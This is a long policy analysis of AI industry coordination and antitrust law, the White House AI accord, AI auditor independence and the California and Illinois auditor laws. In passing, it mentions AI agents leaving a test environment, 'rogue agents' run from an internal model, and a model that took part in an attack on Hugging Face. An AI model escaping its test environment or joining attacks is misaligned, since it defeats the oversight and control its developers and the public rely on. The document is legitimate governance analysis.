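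Safety may not be much of a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional body that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument. They could reply that an untested model threatens people who never bought it, but no court has ruled on that in a case about AI.

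OpenAI says no antitrust waiver is needed, while Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI means testing standards and Amodei means limits on the pace of development. But OpenAI's own ideas have since moved closer to the kind of coordination that carries more antitrust risk. On 30 November, according to Ya Libnan, its co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Under their proposal, developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. The companies would face little antitrust risk if Congress imposed such limits, but a private agreement among three competitors would not have that protection.

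Uncertainty about the law can also discourage cooperation that is probably legal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the labs that working with competitors could attract regulators' attention, and notes that Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on what is allowed. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

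An earlier Lawfare article proposes that the two agencies restore and update those guidelines and say that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, has asked the agencies for similar guidance covering joint work on standards and safety testing. Guidance would reassure the companies about federal enforcement, but it wouldn't bind the courts, so a competitor that lost business because of an unlawful agreement could still sue for three times its losses.

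### Gomez's "cartel" and how to keep the body open

Aidan Gomez of Cohere published his "cartel" charge on 13 September, two days before OpenAI confirmed the joint work. He did not object to safety rules as such, but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

His later conduct fits that. Cohere signed the Paris call in November alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was willing to accept common standards with the companies he had criticised. Governments helped create the call, and anyone can still sign it. But it is unclear how anyone would enforce it, so signing was a smaller commitment for Cohere than joining a body with sanctions might be.

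A standards body can shut out a competitor without naming it. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit feared that a fire-safety association would approve plastic conduit, so they recruited people to join the association and vote against approval at its annual meeting. They won the vote. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel company behind the effort had no immunity from antitrust liability. The association was private, but many state and local governments adopted its standards as law, so the vote kept plastic conduit out of much of the market. An AI standard could gain similar force if large customers or insurers began to require it.

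Costs can exclude small firms even if nobody intends it. David Sacks raised this objection to the legislation Amodei proposed in November, which would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He called it "regulatory capture", since big labs can absorb these fixed costs and companies with many small custom models cannot. Axios replied that smaller models carry risks too, especially ones that people can download and alter. Since both could be right, a standards body might charge small developers less, or apply its rules only to models above a capability threshold, but it couldn't exempt a dangerous model just because a small company had built it.

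Some terms would make the Standards Authority easier to defend, both in court and against Gomez:

- **Open membership.** Any developer that meets stated conditions can join on the same terms as the founders, with a vote.
- **Published criteria.** The body publishes what a model or an auditor must do to pass, and gives reasons when one fails. It can keep dangerous test questions secret and still publish the standard.
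- **Appeal.** A developer or auditor that loses can take the decision to people whom its competitors did not choose.
- **Limits on what members discuss.** Prices, customers and launch plans stay out of the meetings, and the body's own staff handle confidential test results.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) supports the case for an appeal. The exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two non-member brokers, without telling the brokers why or giving them a hearing. The Court held that this broke antitrust law. The exchange's legal duty to regulate itself did not excuse cutting off competitors without a fair procedure. The Standards Authority would have no such duty to cite in its defense.

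In 2004, Congress passed a law requiring courts to apply the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards through open, balanced procedures with due process, appeals and consensus. If such an organisation notifies the Justice Department and the FTC of its work, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses from the organisation, instead of three times as much. This protection does not cover the companies that take part, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face claims for triple damages. The law also does not protect agreements to divide up a market or fix prices.

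Open membership could also reduce safety, because developers with weaker practices could join and vote for weaker rules. Independent board members could prevent that, as long as the developers don't choose them. Stronger sanctions carry more legal risk. The body could publish a failed test with fairly little legal risk if the finding was accurate. The risk would be much greater if its members agreed to deny a failing developer something it needed to stay in business. Google, for example, sells cloud computing to other AI companies, and a joint decision to cut one of them off could look like a boycott.

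### Objections from Zuckerberg and from supporters of public rules

Mark Zuckerberg opposes industry-wide coordination. In *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Gold (2026) relayed reports that he advised Trump against a standards body. His reasons are known mostly second-hand. Meta did join the Frontier Model Forum and sign the White House accord, but neither lets a competitor decide whether Meta may release a model. Zuckerberg seems willing to accept shared commitments if Meta judges its own compliance.

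A reasonable argument for that position is that companies working separately can try different methods, whereas developers who all use the same tests may all miss the same danger. The argument against it is that a company that delays a model by two months to fix a problem may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei wants coordination largely for this reason, though coordination also worries antitrust lawyers.

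Other critics think the planned body would have too little power over its founders. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so its investors stood to gain or lose a great deal from any rule on the pace of AI development. Karpf's objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a chief executive still answers to investors and may have a less careful successor. Stan reports that Bill Gates has also called self-regulation insufficient for AI.

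Amodei has moved further towards legislation since September, and by November he was asking for rules that covered every developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly companies may use AI to build more powerful AI. Ya Libnan quotes him as saying that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". A voluntary body could still try out tests and train auditors before Congress acts, but it could not bind a developer that stayed out.

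For supporters of public rules, the main question is who sets the standard. ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* would have a regulator set it, drawing on industry practice, government analysis and independent research. The regulator could raise the standard but never lower it. If a threat developed faster than the rules, the government could use an emergency power, and a court would promptly review its actions. Ramzanali and Lenhart also want Congress to create an expert agency, but theirs would cover competition and data protection as well as safety. They think rules for a handful of frontier developers would leave out many of the problems those companies cause or worsen.

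The law professor Stavros Gadinis distrusts government control more, and in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) he prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The summer's improvised restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI lend some support to his concern. ARI's proposed court review and ban on lowering standards would limit political interference, though a hostile administration could still appoint a weak regulator or cut the agency's staff. For the planned authority to be independent, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would also have to give up control over its board and budget, and they have not published any commitment to do so.

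Representative Greg Casar of Texas thinks neither standards nor slower development would be enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. "Blog posts are nice," Casar wrote after Amodei's November essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. "Laws are better." Amodei still considers a ban or a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would then build the most powerful AI first.

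## The White House accord and auditors chosen by the companies

Unlike the planned Standards Authority, the White House accord has a published text. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. The one-page text is titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises to monitor its own models and to hire an outside auditor to assess how well it does so, but the accord doesn't create a watchdog.

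*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump posted the text on his social network late that evening. Until then the public had only the signatories' descriptions of it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump predicting that the companies were "really going to be policing each other". None of the four commitments has the companies inspect each other, as nuclear utilities do through INPO.

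### The four commitments

National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes them as four layers:

1. The company sets up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and the possibility that a model hacks into systems or enters them in ways nobody intended.
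2. An internal team determines whether the controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the reports from the team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

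The first commitment applies during training as well as after release. In that respect it goes further than the pre-release review that Hassabis proposed.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The accord states that turning the four steps into law may make sense "over time".

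### The dates set on 3 December

For two months the commitments had no deadlines. Trump had suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". In October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, whose four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson of the FTC. The task force had formally adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

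Members of the task force met the companies on 3 December, and the White House then announced these dates, as CNA reported:

| Step | Date | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Announce a process for implementing internal controls | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Committed |
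| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim" to do so |

The board meeting is the only step that the companies only aim to take, so a company that misses this date won't have broken a commitment. Perhaps their representatives didn't want to make a promise on behalf of their boards.

Under the announced dates, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee may then meet before the auditor has finished any work, because there is no announced date for a first audit report. There is also none for working controls. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* describes the December announcement as a roadmap and timetable for technical controls, so the controls themselves could come much later.

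Outsiders will also find some of these steps hard to check. The companies agreed to announce the control process, but they agreed only to hire an auditor. A company that has not publicly named an auditor by 1 January may therefore still have met the second deadline.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding accord. It does in the sense that companies now have deadlines they can miss, but the accord is still nonbinding, as it was in September.

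The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco. Neither Nvidia nor xAI was among the Forum's six members at the end of 2024, and xAI was still not a member in April 2026. If the two companies haven't joined since, their rivals could draft the standards used to audit them. Opponents of the federal watchdog had raised a similar worry.

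### What would happen to a bad audit

The accord settles very little about what happens before or after an auditor discovers a problem, such as a developer's monitoring failing to notice agents leaving a test environment.

Under the accord, the developer would choose its own auditor. According to National Law Review, the accord sets no qualifications or independence test for auditors and gives the government no part in selecting or approving them. The developer could hire either a specialist such as METR or an accounting firm that has never tested a model. New state laws on auditors may narrow that choice for some companies.

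The auditor would have needed the monitoring records, and probably the internal model, to find the flaw. The accord doesn't specify what an auditor may see or how it should test, so access would depend on the contract. A developer could keep its newest model out of the audit and still truthfully say that it had hired an external auditor.

The standard that the auditor will apply is also uncertain. The auditor assesses whether the controls work "as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so weak controls could pass if they did the little they were designed to do. Responsible Care's certificates had a similar weakness. The minimum standards due in January could help if all six companies adopted the same ones and published them. But the White House called them "internal standards", which suggests that each company may write its own.

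The auditor's report would go to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord doesn't require the company to publish the report, and no agency is assigned to supervise compliance. The accord also doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious finding, such as delaying a release or taking a model offline. If the committee did nothing, the auditor would have no one else to report to under the accord, and a confidentiality clause could stop the auditor from going to the press. INPO's reports are confidential too, but an insurer and a federal regulator can read them.

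National Law Review considers these gaps understandable in a short voluntary agreement, and points out that an auditor chosen by the company can still do a meaningful review. That is fair, since companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. But those firms follow auditing standards that their clients didn't write, and investors can read their opinions. The AI companies could supply much of what is missing by publishing their audit contracts, without waiting for Congress.

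### Enforcement through the Federal Trade Commission

The accord has no penalties, so commentators, including the Cato Institute, have suggested enforcing it through the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on deception. The FTC has to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. If a developer told customers that an outside auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had looked at them, the FTC would have a fairly clear case.

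The FTC's experience with Facebook shows that this can work, but that it can take a long time. In 2011 the agency accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users. The settlement required an outside assessment of the company's privacy programme every two years for twenty years. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found the privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained users' data.

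In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement. A new order required an independent privacy committee on its board and let the FTC approve or remove the outside assessor. It also barred the assessor from relying mainly on what management said. The accord also has a board committee and an outside assessor, but it lacks these protections, which the FTC obtained only after the first arrangement failed.

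Facebook was penalized for violating an existing FTC order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, and in *AMG Capital Management* (2021) the Supreme Court also ended the agency's quickest way to recover customers' money. A developer that broke the accord would probably face an order to change its conduct, and fines only if it violated that order.

The accord's wording would make even the first step difficult. The FTC could establish whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December. It would have much more trouble proving that controls were not "robust", because the accord doesn't define the word. The promise to "aim" for a board meeting is even harder to break. Consumer law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, and it can't be used against a developer that made no promise. The Cato Institute raises the same problem about a new lab that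 never signs. A court might eventually treat the four commitments as the industry's standard of care, but only if somebody sued.

Private citizens can't sue under the FTC Act, so the agency would have to choose to act. Ferguson chairs the FTC and helps lead the task force that negotiated the deadlines. He would know the commitments well, but he might not want to announce that an agreement the president had praised was failing. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would go after bad actors, but not the FTC. Trump may have been thinking of people who misuse AI, so the omission is weak evidence about the accord. State attorneys general have their own consumer laws, and Crowell & Moring lists them among the officials investigating AI harms more aggressively.

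The Cato Institute also worries that the government could enforce the accord too freely. It asks which agency would decide whether a company's controls were robust enough, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. It also asks whether the sanction would be a fine or something closer to a market ban, like the export controls the government imposed on Anthropic. Because the text sets no limits on enforcement, officials could punish a company they disliked and overlook the same fault in another.

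### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have made separate pledges that could give outsiders a much closer view than the accord does. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Amodei's commitment to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access.

An embedded evaluator could watch a model develop over months instead of seeing one release at a time, and might notice that a safeguard had stopped working before anyone considered releasing the model. The developer would also find it harder to prepare for a test if the evaluator was there every day.

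The value of "employee-like" access depends on the contracts. An Anthropic employee can lose access by losing the job, so the term doesn't settle whether the company could remove an evaluator after an unwelcome finding. It also leaves unclear whether evaluators can see everything or only what a typical employee sees, which may exclude the most sensitive projects. By early December 2026, no contract settling these points had become public, nor had any terms on who pays the evaluators or what they may publish without the company's consent.

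An evaluator that depends on one developer for most of its income has a reason to avoid disputes with that developer. An evaluator that refuses the developer's money has to find another way to fund months of expensive work inside an AI company. The multiyear funding that Nguyen and colleagues propose would reduce the pressure on evaluators but not remove it.

The evaluator's freedom to publish matters at least as much. A developer has good reasons to keep some findings secret, such as instructions for getting around a safeguard. But if it can veto the whole report, the public will learn only what the developer wants to share. A contract could let the developer remove specified kinds of dangerous detail within a fixed period, while leaving the evaluator free to publish its conclusion. It could also require the evaluator to state how much the developer removed.

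The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic and OpenAI might try to use their embedded evaluators to meet the December deadline. That would save time, but an evaluator that had spent months alongside a company's safety staff might have to judge controls it had helped to design. Using different organisations for the two jobs would avoid this, if there are enough qualified ones.

### The case for the accord, and its critics

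The Cato Institute likes the accord largely because it leaves much to the companies. AI changes quickly, so detailed rules for testing models could be out of date before they took effect. Under the accord, companies can change their controls as they learn more and hire the auditor who best understands their systems, without waiting for the government to license one. The institute also expects audits to catch faults in a company's procedures before anyone gets hurt. If something does go wrong, the audit record could help a court tell a reckless company from a careful one that had an accident.

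A court can order a company to hand over a report that the public never saw, which strengthens this last argument. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, under a California law on computer fraud. Duball also reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share offering prospectus. Companies facing such claims have good reason to fix what an auditor finds, but they may also prefer a narrow audit that finds little, since a damaging report could become evidence against them. A required minimum scope for audits would address that problem, but the accord doesn't include one.

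Critics object first that the accord carries no legal consequences. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm from AI. Crowell & Moring point out that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023, and that models are now far more powerful and cause greater concern.

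The Cato Institute concedes that smaller companies had no say in rules that may come to govern them, and that today's leading labs may not lead for long. It also calls the industry's duties "explicit and clear", which is hard to reconcile with its own question about who decides what "robust" means. Its case for flexibility is persuasive for technical methods, which probably should change as models do. Flexibility is a much weaker reason for omitting rules on who reads an audit or what happens after a bad one, since those rules wouldn't go out of date when a new model appeared.

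Some signatories don't think the accord is sufficient either. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and Amodei said after the signing that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion". Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, but according to Tam in *United States*, none had become law by late November.

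## Laws that register or license AI auditors

The White House accord leaves each developer free to decide who is qualified to audit it. In 2026, California and Illinois passed laws that reduce this freedom. California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one, while Illinois requires the largest developers to hire one every year. Under both states' laws, developers can still choose and pay their own auditors. In November, California's government proposed changes that could end this.

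### California's register of auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. One, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. The enacted text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open the register. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit checks the internal controls that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. A test that a developer commissions purely for its own information would probably not count.

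Any person, partnership or corporation that assesses AI systems for others can register. There is no exam, and the law doesn't tell the agency to judge an applicant's competence first. Instead, the applicant must disclose:

- its name, contact details and any professional certificates
- the California laws under which it carries out audits
- a description of its services, in no more than 500 words
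- its standard procedure, including the standards it applies and its grounds for claiming that its methods are accurate.

The agency publishes this information, although an auditor may black out trade secrets in its procedure. An auditor has 90 days to report any important change. The agency's website must also state that registration is not an endorsement by California. Registered auditors must staff each audit with people competent to do it, but the agency might not learn that an auditor had broken this rule until somebody complained.

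AB 1405 defines independence mainly by the conflicts of interest it forbids. An auditor may not audit a developer if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. A reasonable audit fee does not by itself count as such a tie. Auditors may not assess controls that they designed or operated, so an embedded evaluator that helped build a developer's safeguards could not later audit them. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the audited work as an employee of the developer.

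People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier draft would have also barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that restriction, so an auditor could apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

At the end of an audit, the developer receives a signed report on the results, their basis and possible remedies for any deficiencies. The auditor must also list what it did not assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access it had. That list could be the most useful part, since a developer could no longer keep its newest model out of an audit without the auditor noting the omission. The auditor must keep the report for ten years, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

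The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the state's attorney general. It must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditor may not punish its employees for doing so.

The law treats licensed accountants differently, counting them as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The accounting firms that already audit large companies could therefore enter the market easily, overseen mostly by a regulator with more expertise in accounting than in AI.

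### A higher status for some auditors

The other law, SB 813, lets the agency designate some auditors as independent verification organisations. These have proven expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the measurements for that assessment. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the application requirements, the selection criteria and the procedure for suspending or removing an organisation. The agency must publish the requirements and criteria.

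The enacted text sets this deadline only for the rules, so California could meet it without having designated any verifiers. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it instead as a deadline for certifying verifiers.

An applicant must show its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. When it sets the criteria, the agency must consider whether an organisation is free from the assessed company's control and has staff with technical expertise. The company may pay the organisation at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency's procedure for removing organisations must cover problems including false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

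Each organisation must report to the agency and the legislature once a year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the organisation's methods and describes any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. The organisation may redact sensitive details but has to explain what kind of material it removed and why.

BSA, a trade association for software companies, criticised the bill in August for setting few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. It also wanted legislators to establish where independent verification was necessary before regulating the organisations that might do it. The first objection still applies to the enacted law, which leaves nearly all the minimum requirements to the agency. That may be sensible in a young field, but nobody can judge how strict the designation is until the agency publishes its criteria.

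Developers also have little reason to use these organisations. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a voluntary framework, and the law explicitly does not require any company to be audited. Under earlier versions, a private body would have certified AI models, and a developer sued over injuries or property damage could have used the certificate as a defence. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the plaintiff could try to rebut. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not decide the case.

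The shield from lawsuits could have caused injured people to lose cases because a verifier had missed something. It would also have given companies a strong reason to look for a lenient verifier. The legislature removed the shield but did not replace it with another incentive for developers to volunteer for verification.

Newsom later ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The statutory deadlines have not changed.

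### Annual audits in Illinois

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The article describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. Illinois was the first to require an independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit requirement as a step beyond laws that rely on documents the developers write.

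The audit requirement covers frontier developers with revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding year. The law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* explains that the law applies to any developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois, even if only part of the activity happens there, so companies headquartered elsewhere can be covered too.

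The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own safety framework. Each large developer has to write this framework, follow it, publish it and update it every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the bill, lists what a framework must cover:

- how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks
- cybersecurity
- internal governance
- evaluations by third parties
- risks from models that the developer uses internally.

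The last item means an audit can cover internal models like the one behind most of July's rogue agents. The law also has rules on auditors' access, on how long to keep results and on publication, none of which the White House accord contains.

A developer can still set itself modest goals and pass an audit. The chemical industry's certificates had the same weakness. Illinois reduces the problem by listing subjects every framework must cover and by making the frameworks public so outsiders can compare them, but a framework can cover a subject such as cybersecurity without promising much.

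The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million. Those maximums equal 0.2 and 0.6 percent of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold, and would be trivial for the biggest developers. An audit could do more damage as evidence that a developer ignored its published framework, which the law requires it to follow.

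| | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A register of auditors | A designation for expert auditors | An annual audit |
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | No | No | Yes, above $500 million in revenue |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Main consequence | Removal from the register | Suspension or loss of the designation | Fines on the developer of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
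| Key date | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028, for the rules | 1 January 2028, for the audit duty |

The Illinois audits will probably begin before California requires auditors to register. Even after 2029, an auditor that works only on Illinois compliance may not have to register in California, since AB 1405 appears to cover only audits under California law.

### What California proposed in November

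Newsom published a report with further recommendations on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts: Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman. The recommendations cover only catastrophic risks and would replace much of SB 813's voluntary approach with legal duties.

The state would set minimum standards for developers, and licensed verification organisations would turn those standards into test procedures. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, verifiers would assess models continuously, with enough access to do so, and would give state regulators their unredacted findings. Sharing the findings would close a large gap in AB 1405, under which the developer may be the only one to read an unfavourable report.

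Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes four proposals that affect auditors and the people who might help them:

- The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or lacked technical expertise.
- The state would consider assigning auditors to developers, instead of letting developers hire them.
- A surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors would help fund CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project.
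- Legal protection for AI whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees.

The surcharge would take a share of audit fees to fund computing. It would not make auditors' pay independent, since developers could still pay their auditors directly. It might also encourage a developer to buy a smaller audit unless the state fixed a minimum scope. CalCompute could help indirectly if auditors were able to run tests on it.

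Wider whistleblower protection matters to auditors because a company can hide things from them more easily than from its own staff. Former employees can speak without risking their current job, though a confidentiality agreement may still discourage them. Contractors may know about problems in work the developer outsourced.

The report also proposes letting the state order a shutdown if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court. An auditor who discovered an extreme danger could then report it to an authority with the power to stop it.

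None of this is law yet. Saxena reported on 26 November, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office. Legislators were due back in Sacramento on 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the statement that Jefferson Public Radio quotes doesn't mention assigning auditors. Anthropic welcomed the discussion of independent evaluation but didn't endorse assigning auditors.

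### Why the choice of auditor matters

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs so that the labs will want to keep working with them.

Auditors can face this pressure even if the developer makes no threats. Suppose an auditor finds a safeguard that fails under unusual conditions and must decide whether to call the failure a serious deficiency. The auditor could lose next year's contract over a harsh report, while a mild one will probably have no consequences unless an accident exposes it. Without writing anything false, the auditor could describe the problem more gently or leave a doubtful area outside the audit's scope.

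Even if every auditor resisted this pressure, developers could still choose those whose methods happened to find fewer problems. Those auditors would win more work and gain more experience, and could eventually look like the best qualified. SB 813's ban on payments that depend on an audit's result would not prevent this, because developers would reward these auditors with later contracts.

Free access can create a similar dependence. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits, according to Stan's article, which Senator Jerry McNerney reposted on his website. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. METR still published a good deal that embarrassed OpenAI, and the free credits don't show that it softened its findings. But an investigator that can't afford a large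 investigation without help from the company it is investigating is in a weak position if the company refuses.

### State assignment, pooled fees and rotation

If the state assigned auditors to developers, either by officials' choice or by lottery, a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract or drop a strict one. But officials would need to know which auditors could handle which risks, and a hostile administration could send its favourites to a company it disliked. A lottery among licensed auditors with the right expertise would limit favouritism. Developers would lose the freedom to hire whoever understands their systems best, a freedom the Cato Institute counts among the accord's strengths.

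With pooled fees, developers would pay into a common fund that paid each auditor a set amount. Developers could then no longer withhold payment or bargain over the price after an unwelcome finding. Pooling would do much less about the pressure Saurous described if the developer still chose the auditor. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. The federation objects that safety claims currently rely on developers' own tests or on vendors they have selected.

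Mandatory rotation limits how long an auditor can keep the same client. In financial auditing, American law requires the lead partners on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, and the European Union normally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten. An auditor has less reason to please a client it is about to lose. But there are only a few frontier developers, so an auditor leaving one would probably hope to work for another, and a reputation for strictness might not help. Each new team would also have to learn an unfamiliar system.

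The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment there, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

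1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. A separate technical team went back and repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but 59 percent actually did. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

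The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. This was better than the result the American chemical industry got from certification. A likely reason is that Gujarat's auditors measured the pollution itself and the regulator could punish plants for exceeding the limit.

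The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show whether random assignment or a central pool would have worked alone. The repeat measurements may have been essential, because an auditor with no fear of losing a client could still save effort by inventing numbers. If California assigned auditors but never checked their work, it would be adopting only part of what the experiment tested.

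Rotation has weaker support. In *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements* (Dopuch, King and Schwartz, 2001), participants played auditors in a laboratory game, and those who had to rotate were less willing to issue reports biased in management's favour. That supports the basic theory, but the game leaves out most of the work of learning about a new client.

Italian companies have had to change audit firms periodically since 1975. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that new auditors worked about 17 percent more hours than normal in their first year while charging about 16 percent less, then recovered the discount through higher fees. It also found some evidence that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change. Since every company had to rotate, this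 wasn't an experiment, but it suggests that unfamiliarity with a company makes auditing harder and may make it less reliable. These problems could be worse in AI, where a developer's systems may change substantially within a year.

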